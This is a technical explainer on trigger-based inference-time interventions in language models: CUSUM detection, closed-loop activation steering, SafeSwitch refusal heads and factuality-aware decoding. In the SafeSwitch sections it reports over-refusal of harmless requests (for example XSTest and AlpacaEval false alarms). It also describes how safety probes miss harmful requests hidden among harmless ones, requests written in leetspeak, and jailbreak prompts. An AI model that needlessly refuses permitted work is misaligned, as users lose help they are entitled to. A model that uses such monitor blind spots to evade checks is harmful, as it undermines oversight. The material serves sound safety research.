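A simple trigger with memory fires only if at least k of the last n tokens exceed the threshold. *From Judgment to Interference* uses a similar count of harmful tokens, and *Predict, Don't React* requires two in a row. If 1% of harmless tokens exceed the threshold independently, only about 0.01% of ten-token windows contain three or more that do. However, a trigger that requires three such tokens fires at least two tokens after the first one.

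A count treats a reading just over the threshold the same as a very high one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard method in industrial quality control, keeps this information:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t), fire when S_t ≥ H

The increment x_t measures the evidence from token t. It is positive when the reading is more typical of unwanted text and negative when it is more typical of ordinary text. Ideally it is log(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of that reading in unwanted and ordinary text. If ordinary tokens contribute −1, unwanted tokens contribute +2 and H is 6, then starting from zero, the sum returns to zero within two ordinary tokens of a single stray +2, while an unwanted passage sets off the alarm at its third token. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long harmless stretch from building up a negative sum that would delay a later alarm.

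Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much this kind of memory helps in detecting when a response first departs from its source documents. The detectors used features of the text and the model's token probabilities, not activations, and all had thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. In the cases each detector caught, the average delay was 30.8 tokens for a linear classifier without memory and 17.9 for a non-linear one without memory. Adding a CUSUM to the non-linear classifier brought this down to 13.4, so switching to a non-linear classifier reduced the delay almost three times as much as adding memory did. Every detector missed most cases at this false-alarm rate. A recurrent network with a CUSUM had a delay of only 11.5 tokens but caught 24% of cases, compared with 40% for the non-linear classifier without memory.

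For some running scores, the chance of ever crossing the alarm level by mistake is guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit, under suitable assumptions about ordinary text. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from such a score to detect when a compressed model's output is degenerating. Its working version resets like a CUSUM and uses an alarm score that depends on earlier text. These changes remove the guarantee, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured.

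Memory can also determine how long the action lasts. A trigger re-evaluated at every token applies the action only while the signal is high. A false alarm then affects just one token, but the action can stop mid-sentence while it is still needed. A latch, a trigger that stays on once fired, prevents this, but one false alarm then affects the rest of the response. GAVEL's conversation-long window is a kind of latch, because an element that has appeared once counts until the conversation ends.

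An action can also last longer than a single token without continuing for the whole response. It can run for a fixed number of tokens, or the trigger can have two thresholds, switching on at 0.75, say, and off only when the signal falls below 0.5. The right duration depends on how long the unwanted state normally lasts. In Itkin's data, a hallucinated token was followed by another 91% of the time, and hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens. An action lasting around ten tokens would suit such passages better than one lasting a single token or the whole response.

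### How small error rates add up

A trigger that checks every token has the same problem as a maximum taken over many tokens: small error rates add up. At 0.1% per token and 1,000 independent tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

About 63% of harmless responses would set off the trigger at least once. To keep that share to 1%, the false-trigger rate would have to be about 0.001% per token. Itkin similarly notes that for responses of about 120 tokens, a 1% rate per response requires roughly 0.01% per token.

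Signals at neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, because the positions share almost all of their context and later ones attend to earlier ones. In text without hallucinations, the scores that Itkin's recurrent detector gave to neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, although part of this came from the detector's own memory. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) introduces further dependence by scoring windows of 64 tokens and starting a new one every 32, so each window shares half its tokens with the next.

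As a result, false alarms come in clumps. Suppose the average is still one false firing per 1,000 tokens, but the firings come in runs of ten, so there is one run per 10,000 tokens. The chance that a 1,000-token response contains a false alarm is then about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if firings were independent, but an affected response has many of them. False alarms also cluster by subject. A conversation about poisons in detective novels could set off a trigger dozens of times while thousands of conversations about cooking never do. Clumping also makes it less useful to require several high readings before intervening, since a second high reading right after the first adds little new evidence. Because the rate per token doesn't determine the rate per response, a developer needs to count false alarms over whole responses from realistic traffic.

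The other common mistake is to forget how rare the bad cases are. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is bad, and that a trigger catches 95% of bad requests and flags 1% of good ones. Out of a million requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 flags, 95 are right, or about 0.9%. Catching every bad request would raise this to 1.0%, because nearly all the flags come from good requests. For half of the flags to be right, the trigger could flag no more than about 0.01% of good requests. If it flagged 8.8% of them, as GAVEL did on UltraChat, about 0.1% of flags would be right even if it caught every bad request.

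A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If both checks have the same error rates and the system acts only when both flag a request, it acts on about 90 bad requests and 100 good ones, so nearly half of the flags are right. A trigger that takes little compute can therefore work well as a first stage even when almost all of its flags are wrong, but it is much less suitable for ending a response on its own.

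### When the action changes the signal

The calculations so far treat the text as given, which is correct for a monitor that only reports. A trigger that also acts creates a feedback loop, because its action can change the next token, which then becomes input to the model and affects the activations that determine the next signal. Given the same random numbers, the output matches the unmodified model's until the trigger first fires, after which the two can diverge.

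A logit change affects later signals only through the chosen token. Suppose the trigger lowers the score of an insult, but the sampler picks the same harmless word it would have picked anyway. The text and the model's stored keys and values are then unchanged, and so is the next signal. If the sampler picks a different word, every later signal may differ.

An activation edit after layer l also changes the keys and values that higher layers store at that position, and later tokens attend to these even if the chosen word stays the same. Whether this affects the signal depends on where the program reads it. Activations at layer l depend only on layers up to l, so if the program reads the signal there, just before the edit, earlier edits can change it only through the chosen tokens, as with a logit change. A signal read at a higher layer also responds directly to the edit, including at the current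 token, so it may fall immediately even if the words don't improve.

A made-up example shows what a loop can do. Suppose that an unwanted signal s would stay at 1 without intervention, that the trigger fires whenever s is above 0, and that each firing lowers the next value by 0.5:

s_{t+1} = 0.8 s_t + 0.2 − 0.5 m_t

where m_t is 1 when the trigger fires and 0 when it doesn't. From a start of 1, the signal goes to 0.50, 0.10, −0.22, 0.02, −0.28, −0.02, 0.18 and −0.16. The trigger fires on the first three tokens, switches itself off by succeeding, and then flickers as the context pulls the signal back up. In the long run it is on for about two tokens in five. A latch would end the flicker, but would push the signal all the way down to −1.5, far beyond what the threshold required.

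If each firing lowers the signal by only 0.1, the signal drifts down from 1 and settles at 0.5, which is still above the threshold, so the trigger never switches off. In a real response, repeated edits can cause a worse problem if they push the text into a state that was absent from the data used to build the signal, such as garbled repetition. The signal may then look fine even though the output is useless.

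### Controllers with a target

Engineers in other fields have long managed such loops with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which set the strength of an action from the error, the gap between a target and the current reading. The proportional term grows with the current error. On its own it usually stops short of the target, because the action weakens as the error shrinks, until it only balances whatever is acting against it. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while any error remains. It can remove the error but may carry the system past the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swings.

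Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that several common steering methods amount to proportional control, and added the other two terms:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here u(k) is the steering vector for layer k, r(k) is the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired examples at that layer, and the three K values are adjustable gains. In a small pretrained Qwen model, proportional steering alone left a lasting gap between the two averages. Adding the integral term removed the gap but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

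The index k counts layers, not tokens. The program calculates the vectors from training examples before generation begins and then uses them for every response. PID steering can therefore correct for how earlier layers alter a steering push, but it doesn't adjust to the response being generated. In the toxicity tests, it reduced toxic output from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. The best competing methods reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The advantage on Gemma is smaller than the reported variation of 0.21 points in each result, so most of the benefit there comes from steering in general rather than from the PID method.

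*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs a PID controller over time in models that control robots. Abrupt changes in the steered neurons can make a robot's movements oscillate, and the derivative term helps suppress the oscillation. The gains have to be set cautiously because noise in the readings affects the derivative term most. Token-level signals in text can also jump from one word to the next, so the same caution probably applies there.

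### A fixed budget of steered tokens

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, November 2026) is the fullest study of timing in text generation. It compares rules for choosing which tokens to steer, with the same steering vector, strength and budget p (the share of tokens a rule could steer) for every rule. A rule that produces a larger effect must therefore be choosing better moments.

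The steering vector v comes from ten SAE features that are more active in text with the behaviour in question than in neutral text. The signal is the dot product of the residual stream with u, which is v or its reverse, whichever points towards the desired behaviour. A low signal means that the text is off target, so these triggers fire when the signal drops. The rule without memory, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), is a hard threshold:

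steer token t if h_t · u ≤ τ

The researchers adjusted τ until the rule steered the share p of tokens. They did this with steering switched on, because steering changes the later signals. With a threshold set on unsteered text, the rule would have steered a smaller share.

CFP can't distinguish one odd word in a passage that is on target from a steady slide away from it. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds memory. It first converts the signal into ŝ_t, the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the calibration text, and then computes

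e_t = s* − ŝ_t
ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t
p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to the range 0 to 1

The error e_t is the shortfall from the target s*. The running average ē_t gives recent errors more weight than old ones, and with the published β of 0.2 it covers roughly the last five tokens. The program steers token t with probability p_t and adjusts the constant p₀ to meet the budget. CLABS is a controller with a proportional term and a fading integral term. It varies how often the program steers and keeps the steering strength fixed.

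To find gains that keep the loop steady, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the signal responds to steering in a straight line:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) β₀ + g m_t + noise

This has the same form as the made-up loop above. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the signal that carries over to the next token, β₀ is the level without steering, and g is the amount by which steering one token raises the next signal. With a = φ − g κ_p, the loop is stable if

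0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a) / β

In the model, the average error then settles at a constant value and its fluctuations stay bounded. The first condition prevents the response to the current token from reversing the error. The second limits the influence of memory. For the gains in the experiments (κ_p = 1.0, κ_i = 0.2), the first condition means that g can't exceed φ, so steering one token must raise the next signal by less than one standard deviation. The second condition then holds automatically.

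The theory also shows that memory reduces the remaining error without removing it, because old errors fade from the average. For instance, if φ is 0.8, g is 0.5 and p₀ stays the same, adding the memory term with κ_i = 0.2 reduces the remaining error by an eighth. In the experiments, however, the researchers reset p₀ for each version to match the budget.

The proof applies only while p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is doubtful with the published gains. With κ_p at 1.0, a change of one standard deviation in the signal moves p_t across its entire range. If the signal is roughly normal and keeps the spread it had in calibration, p_t falls strictly between 0 and 1 on at most about 38% of tokens. On the rest, the rule simply steers or doesn't, much like CFP. The signal couldn't grow without limit in this model in any case, because each push has a fixed size and the effect of past pushes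 fades. A badly tuned loop would instead swing between steering nearly every token and steering none.

The straight-line response is also a strong simplification. CLABS reads the signal just before the edit at the same layer, so an edit affects later signals only through the chosen words. An edit that leaves the word unchanged has no effect on the next signal, while one that changes "not" to "very" may have a large effect. The constant g is at best an average over both cases.

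Broader evidence suggests that steering outcomes are not linear either. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered responses from three models, covering 150 target concepts. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because stronger steering increasingly made the answers incoherent. The useful range of strengths differed widely between concepts. They steered every token and judged whole responses, so their results don't measure g. But the results do show that a response can get worse while a signal moves further in the desired direction, which CLABS would count as progress.

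### How much the choice of moment adds

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three targets: less toxic text, more fearful text and sadder text. CFP and CLABS had the largest effects of the budgeted rules in all six combinations of model and target. With the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random choice, but the differences shrank as the budget grew. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half of the tokens.

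A separate test on Gemma shows what each part of CLABS contributes. Every version steered half of the tokens, and responses were limited to 64 tokens. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text. Without steering, perplexity was 8.4.

| Which tokens the rule steers | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.12 | 9.8 |
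| Tokens chosen by the running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Tokens chosen by the current signal only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Tokens chosen by both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Choosing tokens by the current signal accounts for three quarters of the gain over random choice. Memory adds the remaining 0.03, slightly more than the 0.02 variation between runs. Itkin likewise found that a better signal helped detection more than memory did.

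Four months earlier, largely the same team had published a result that makes the choice of when to steer look less important. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) introduced Stochastic Token Steering, which steers each token with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity, so a more sophisticated rule could add very little. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026), from a different group, also found that changing the next-token probabilities at every step is unnecessary.

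Random choice did much worse on emotions. On Gemma, steering a random half of the tokens raised the probability of fear by 0.108, compared with 0.251 when the rule steered 90% of them. For toxicity, the corresponding figures were 0.237 and 0.263. This may be because a few different words early on are enough to turn a response away from insults, whereas fearful text needs continued steering. Good timing therefore helps much more with fear than with toxicity.

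The two papers also disagree about the random baseline. Steering a random half of the tokens reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 0.237 in July but by only 0.12 in the November test, where CLABS reduced it by 0.24. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier responses were up to twice as long and the steering vectors came from different examples, but they suggest that the advantage of a well-timed rule depends heavily on the set-up. Keeping the steering strength constant may also exaggerate that advantage. In the July experiments, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so a random rule could close some of the gap by steering more strongly, with some loss of fluency.

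The benefit for text quality is more consistent. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity vector to ordinary instructions on Gemma. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with full steering. When they steered half of the tokens, it was 23.9 with CLABS, 24.5 with CFP and 30.2 with random choice. Two language models used as judges rated the CLABS responses better than the unsteered ones in about 56% of comparisons, and the CFP responses slightly more often. With the fear vector and half of the tokens steered, they more often rated the unsteered responses better than those from either rule, which suggests that good timing limits the damage from steering but doesn't eliminate it when the target is unhelpful.

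For most purposes, a threshold on the current signal provides most of the benefit, and memory adds a small improvement that matters most when the budget is tight. However, these experiments test only when to steer within a response, not whether the response needs steering. Even the smallest budget, 10%, allows about 100 interventions in a response of 1,000 tokens. A safety trigger that should fire in almost no conversations must operate at a far lower rate, and a rule that does well with a fixed budget may still produce too many false alarms in that setting.

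## Changing the next-token scores when the trigger fires

A change to the logits is the lightest action that a trigger can set off. It happens after the last layer, costs one addition per affected token, and leaves everything the model has computed so far intact. If s_t is the signal at step t, θ the threshold and b_i the amount to add to token i, the rule is

z_i′ = z_i + b_i if s_t > θ, and z_i′ = z_i otherwise

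This is a logit bias that applies only when the trigger fires.

### The arithmetic of a triggered change

The rule that adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b follows from the softmax formula. Let R be the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens except i. Then

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_i) + R), so p_i / (1 − p_i) = exp(z_i) / R

Adding b to z_i multiplies exp(z_i) by exp(b) and doesn't touch R, so the odds change by the same factor.

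Suppose the model is about to answer a harmful request. The logits for its first word are 2.0 for "Sure", 0.5 for "Sorry" and 0 for everything else, treated as a single entry. The trigger fires, and the program adds 4 to the logit for "Sorry".

| First word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 2.0 | 74% | 2.0 | 7.5% |
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 16% | 4.5 | 91.5% |
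| Everything else | 0 | 10% | 0 | 1% |

The odds of "Sorry" rise by a factor of e⁴ (54.6), from about 0.2 to 10.7. "Sure" is still 7.4 times as likely as everything other than these two tokens, because the ratio between two tokens' probabilities doesn't change when their logits stay the same.

A value of b that is large enough in one context can be far too small in another. If "Sorry" had started at 0.1% instead of 16%, adding 4 would have raised it to only about 5%, and reaching 50% would have required adding 6.9. A constant b that works when the model is only somewhat likely to comply may therefore fail when it is very likely to comply, which is when the developer needs the intervention most.

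The effect also depends on the sampler. Most systems divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, adding 4 to a token's logit becomes adding 8 after the division, which multiplies the token's odds by about 3,000. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so only the ranking matters. In the example, b would have no effect until it exceeded 1.5, at which point it would change the word.

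A signal from the last layer can be used to change the current token's logits, but it arrives too late to change the computation inside the layers for that token. *SafeRI* (2026), a safety method for models that process images and text, computes a risk score from the final layer and uses it to switch on a small set of extra weights. The layers have already run by then, so the extra weights take effect one token later.

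A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is too large for anyone to choose sensible constants b_i by hand, so the systems below calculate them, either with a second output matrix or by scoring the most likely candidates one at a time.

### SafeSwitch: two probes and a second output matrix

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, used a triggered logit change to make models refuse harmful requests. The trigger has two probes, each a small neural network with 64 hidden units. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, the other the probability that the model will comply. The signal is their product:

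p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply

A harmful response requires both a harmful request and a model that complies. If the request scores 0.95 for harm but only 0.3 for compliance, the product is 0.29 and the system does not intervene, since the model will probably refuse anyway. Han and colleagues chose to score harm and compliance separately after plotting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In the deeper layers, the boundary between safe and harmful requests was nearly at right angles to the boundary between complying and refusing. The product also scored at least 4 F1 points higher than a single probe trained to predict harmful responses directly.

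SafeSwitch judges whether a request is harmful before generation begins, because harmfulness depends only on the request and the first probe became less accurate when applied after part of the answer had been generated. It judges whether the model will comply after three generated tokens, because compliance becomes clearer once the model has started writing. Combining the two judgements this way gave an F1 above 90% for Llama and above 87% for the other models. Waiting for five tokens helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

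The trigger fires when the product exceeds 0.5. Two probes that each output a probability of 0.7 don't fire it, because their product is 0.49. Users can lower the threshold to make the system more cautious or raise it to make it more permissive.

When the trigger fires, SafeSwitch changes the output matrix T, which turns the final activation vector h into logits. In the published version, a "refusal head" T_R takes the place of T. In the preprint, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), the refusal head is an addition:

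z′ = (T + T_R) h = z + T_R h

The two forms can express the same changes, because replacing one matrix with another is the same as adding the difference between them. The second form makes the logit change clearer. The amount b_i is the dot product of h with token i's row in T_R, so it depends on both the context and the token. For example, "Sorry" can get a large boost at the start of an answer and none in the middle of an explanation.

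To train the refusal head, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals that gave reasons, then fine-tuned the output matrix to produce them. This matrix holds about 6% of the model's parameters. Because the rest stayed frozen, the stored keys and values remain valid after switching heads, and the model can continue without recomputing them.

### What the switch gains over leaving the head on

Han and colleagues compared the switched head with the unmodified model, a head that was always on, and a prompt telling the model to refuse anything harmful and explain why. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain harmful requests, and their scores are the percentage of requests the model complied with. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, and a higher score means fewer needless refusals. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers to ordinary instructions with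 GPT-4's, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model and method | SORRY-Bench (lower is better) | TrustLLM (lower is better) | XSTest (higher is better) | AlpacaEval (higher is better) | TriviaQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, unmodified | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety prompt | 49.4 | 10.4 | 63.5 | 29.9 | 67.7 |
| Head always on | 2.3 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 17.2 | 66.9 |
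| Head switched | 6.6 | 7.6 | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, unmodified | 72.6 | 28.1 | 70.5 | 37.9 | 53.7 |
| Safety prompt | 52.7 | 9.7 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Head always on | 2.8 | 2.7 | 40.5 | 20.1 | 51.5 |
| Head switched | 11.1 | 9.0 | 61.5 | 34.9 | 53.7 |
| **Yi-1.5-9B**, unmodified | 71.8 | 36.8 | 74.0 | 28.6 | 44.6 |
| Safety prompt | 40.4 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 44.1 |
| Head always on | 2.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 16.1 | 37.9 |
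| Head switched | 9.0 | 9.5 | 54.0 | 27.0 | 44.6 |
| **Ministral-8B**, unmodified | 80.9 | 37.1 | 79.0 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| Safety prompt | 12.4 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 24.4 |
| Head always on | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Head switched | 7.6 | 12.6 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 58.4 |

Comparisons with an always-on head are good evidence that the trigger condition is worth having. On SORRY-Bench, the switched head achieved 88% to 92% of the always-on head's reduction in compliance. On XSTest, it caused only 30% to 45% of the always-on head's loss. The difference was clearest in Ministral, which became almost useless for harmless requests when the head was always on.

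The safety prompt was usually worse than the switch at both stopping harmful answers and avoiding needless refusals. On Llama it caused slightly fewer needless refusals, but it also stopped few harmful answers. It did better than the switch on TrustLLM with Ministral, but refused most of the XSTest prompts.

The SORRY-Bench scores probably overstate the method's performance, because Han and colleagues built the training data for both the probes and the refusal head from the same benchmark. They tested part of this effect by training Llama's refusal head on TrustLLM requests alone. SORRY-Bench compliance then rose from 6.6% to 29.6%, still about half the unmodified model's rate. A head trained only on SORRY-Bench transferred better, perhaps because SORRY-Bench covers a wider variety of harmful requests. It left TrustLLM compliance at 8.9%, compared with 7.6% for a head trained on both.

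On four other safety benchmarks, SafeSwitch reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 4–13% to 0–4%. These benchmarks are less informative about the method because the model was already fairly safe on them. On HarmBench, one of the four, the safety prompt did slightly better than SafeSwitch (0.5% against 1.0%).

Han and colleagues also used their data to train a model with Circuit Breaker, which permanently alters a model so that harmful outputs disrupt its internal states. Circuit Breaker left SORRY-Bench compliance at 25.0% but scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, with 31.1 against SafeSwitch's 30.6.

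The share of refusals that came with an explanation also rose, from 33% to 70% on Llama and from 33% to 80% on Yi. Neither an abrupt stop nor a fixed bonus for "Sorry" can produce this improvement.

### SafeSwitch's misses and false alarms

Averaged over the four models, the trigger missed 7.0% of cases on SORRY-Bench and 7.8% on TrustLLM. A miss here means that the model gave a harmful answer which the probes had not predicted. False alarms, where the probes predicted a harmful answer but the model's answer was harmless, varied much more:

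| Benchmark | False alarms |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 21.4% |
| TrustLLM | 12.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 9.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | 1.1% |

The AlpacaEval figure is the most worrying for a real service, because AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary instructions and nearly one in ten set off the trigger.

Most of the harmful answers that got through seem to come from the trigger missing harmful requests. With the refusal head always on, the models complied with an average of 2.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, which is roughly how often the action fails. With the trigger controlling the head, the average was 8.6%. The 6.6-point difference is close to the 7.0% miss rate, so better probes would help more than a stronger refusal head.

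Han and colleagues found two common kinds of miss. In one, the subject didn't register as sensitive. An example is a request for a sign promoting Shinto, which SORRY-Bench classifies as unsafe because it promotes a religion. In the other, the harmful request was hidden among harmless ones. One prompt asked for an explanation of quantum computers, code to reverse a linked list, and then an insult about somebody's parenting. The probes were also less accurate for categories in which the models usually complied.

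Most of the reported false alarms came from the first probe. It flagged questions about discrimination under Jim Crow, about bombing the enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3, and about the mosquito. The second probe made a different kind of mistake on a request for a toxic remark written in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits and symbols. The request was harmful, but the probe wrongly predicted that the model would comply, probably because of the unusual style.

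The model can still answer correctly after a false alarm, because the refusal head's output depends on the context. With the head always on, Llama scored 66.9% on TriviaQA, only 1.2 points below normal, but Ministral lost more than half of its correct answers. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how the head was trained as well as on the trigger.

Han and colleagues suspected that some errors occurred because the probes use only the last token's activations. *Before the Last Token* (2026) supports this for misses. It fitted last-token probes on SafeSwitch's training prompts and collected the jailbreak prompts that the probes missed. Many of these produced a clear unsafe signal at earlier tokens that faded by the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score at any position was too noisy. A better method modelled how activations typically change over the course of harmful and harmless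 prompts, then classified each new prompt by which pattern fitted it better. This recovered 236 of 250 misses on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo 3.

### Scoring each candidate for factual errors

SafeSwitch makes one decision and then adjusts the scores of the whole vocabulary, whereas DESCAPE, introduced in *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), applies a separate trigger to each candidate token. DESCAPE aims to keep factual errors out of the text, since later sentences tend to build on an early mistake.

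The signal comes from an experiment on the model. Ryu and colleagues set the output of seven consecutive MLP layers to zero and measured how much this lowered the probability of correct answers to trivia questions. The effect was largest for layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and for layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. For any candidate token v, the signal is then

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_without(v)

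where p_without is the probability with those layers zeroed. A δ of 3 means that the layers make the token about 20 times as likely.

The signal was high for names, numbers and answers and close to zero for words such as "the". It also spiked more often on hallucinated tokens than on others, so DESCAPE treats very high values as a warning. However, this finding comes from comparing the false passages in wrong answers with the rest of those answers. The false passages contain many names and numbers, while the rest includes many function words, so part of the difference may come from the type of word rather than its falsehood.

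Calculating δ directly requires a second run of the model at every step. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict it from the candidate token's embedding and the activations after the chosen layers. The probe predicts how much the token's probability would fall without those layers, not whether the token is true. The training data came from up to 3,000 ordinary questions and needed no true/false labels.

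The prediction, δ̂, changes a candidate's score in one of two ways:

score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ̂(v) − 3) + 0.3 × [0.5 ≤ δ̂(v) < 3]

The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. Adding a number to log p(v) has the same effect on the ranking as adding it to the logit, so the last two terms are b_v. Candidates below 0.5 get no change, those between 0.5 and 3 get a small bonus that multiplies their odds by about 1.35, and those above 3 get a penalty that grows with the excess.

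In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Llama normally answered Finland, while DESCAPE answered Estonia, the correct answer according to the benchmark. With made-up numbers, suppose that "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a δ̂ of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a δ̂ of 2. The score is −0.69 − 1.0 = −1.69 for "Finland" and −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 for "Estonia", so "Estonia" has the higher score.

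DESCAPE uses these scores in a beam search, which keeps several partial answers (here five) and extends the best ones, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary beam search. In the table, answers must be informative as well as truthful to count in the second TruthfulQA column, and FActScore measures the share of correct claims in short biographies. The last two columns are F1 scores for overlap with a short reference answer.

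| Model and method | TruthfulQA, truthful | TruthfulQA, both | FreshQA | FActScore | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, greedy | 62.9 | 44.4 | 33.0 | 47.1 | 25.2 | 54.6 |
| Beam search | 63.6 | 44.9 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 24.4 | 58.5 |
| DESCAPE | 62.0 | 48.5 | 33.2 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 55.6 |
| **Mistral-7B**, greedy | 66.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 54.4 |
| Beam search | 66.9 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 13.7 | 58.4 |
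| DESCAPE | 67.6 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 15.7 | 58.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, greedy | 65.0 | 39.7 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 56.0 |
| Beam search | 65.5 | 41.5 | 33.7 | 41.4 | 20.4 | 56.6 |
| DESCAPE | 66.4 | 42.2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

The only large gain was in Llama's FActScore, which rose by 20 points over greedy decoding. The other two models had no similar gain. Llama's improvement on TruthfulQA came entirely from more informative answers, while the share of truthful ones fell slightly. Llama's answers to short questions also became much longer, averaging 44 tokens instead of 12 on Natural Questions. Ryu and colleagues attribute part of the weak results on short questions to this extra length, because the scoring penalises extra words. When responses were scored only on whether they contained the right answer, DESCAPE matched greedy decoding on Natural Questions and beat it by almost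 8 points on TriviaQA, but longer responses are also more likely to include the right words.

It is doubtful how much of the benefit comes from the signal as described. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the probe's estimate with the true δ, the combined TruthfulQA score fell on all three models (from 48.5 to 46.7 on Llama), even though the estimate put only 56% of Llama's candidates in the same zone as the true value did. The estimate may do better because it smooths out noise, or the differences may be too small to mean much, since two runs of the same configuration on 100 TruthfulQA questions scored 52.8 and 48.2.

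DESCAPE is nearly as fast as greedy decoding, taking 27.5 milliseconds per token on Llama compared with 25.0. Without its rule for ending the search early, it took about twice as long. When the right token already ranked first on the short-answer questions, DESCAPE kept it there at least 98% of the time.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), the method behind Hu and colleagues' finding that steering every step is unnecessary, also scores individual candidates. A second model, the value model, estimates how good the finished response is likely to be if each candidate comes next. When the gate is open, the system adds β times this value V to the candidate's logit:

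p′(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(β V(v))

SIA's trigger is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

SIA intervenes when the entropy H of the output probabilities exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. This section includes SIA more for how it intervenes than for what triggers it, because H is not computed from a feature inside the model. H measures how uncertain the model is about the next token and does not detect harm or falsehood.

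Hu and colleagues compared choosing steps by entropy with choosing them at random, by position (the first tokens only), and by how far back the model's attention reached. They tested all four methods on two small models, with 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Entropy did best at nearly every share of steered tokens. Steering the first few tokens was competitive for safety when the share was small, but it soon stopped improving as the share grew, and it did badly on ordinary instructions.

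In the larger experiments, the best results nearly always came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more sometimes made the responses worse. Qwen3 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, matched their instruction-trained versions on most benchmarks with 20% to 40% of tokens steered. Llama 3 base models matched theirs only on safety. The method needs extra computing resources, since in the main set-up the value model was as large as the model it guided.

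An entropy gate can miss errors because a model can be confidently wrong. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, if "everything else" is a single token, the entropy is only 0.75, so the gate would stay shut even though the model has a 74% chance of starting to comply. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later on, and that high-entropy positions don't always correspond to important decisions.

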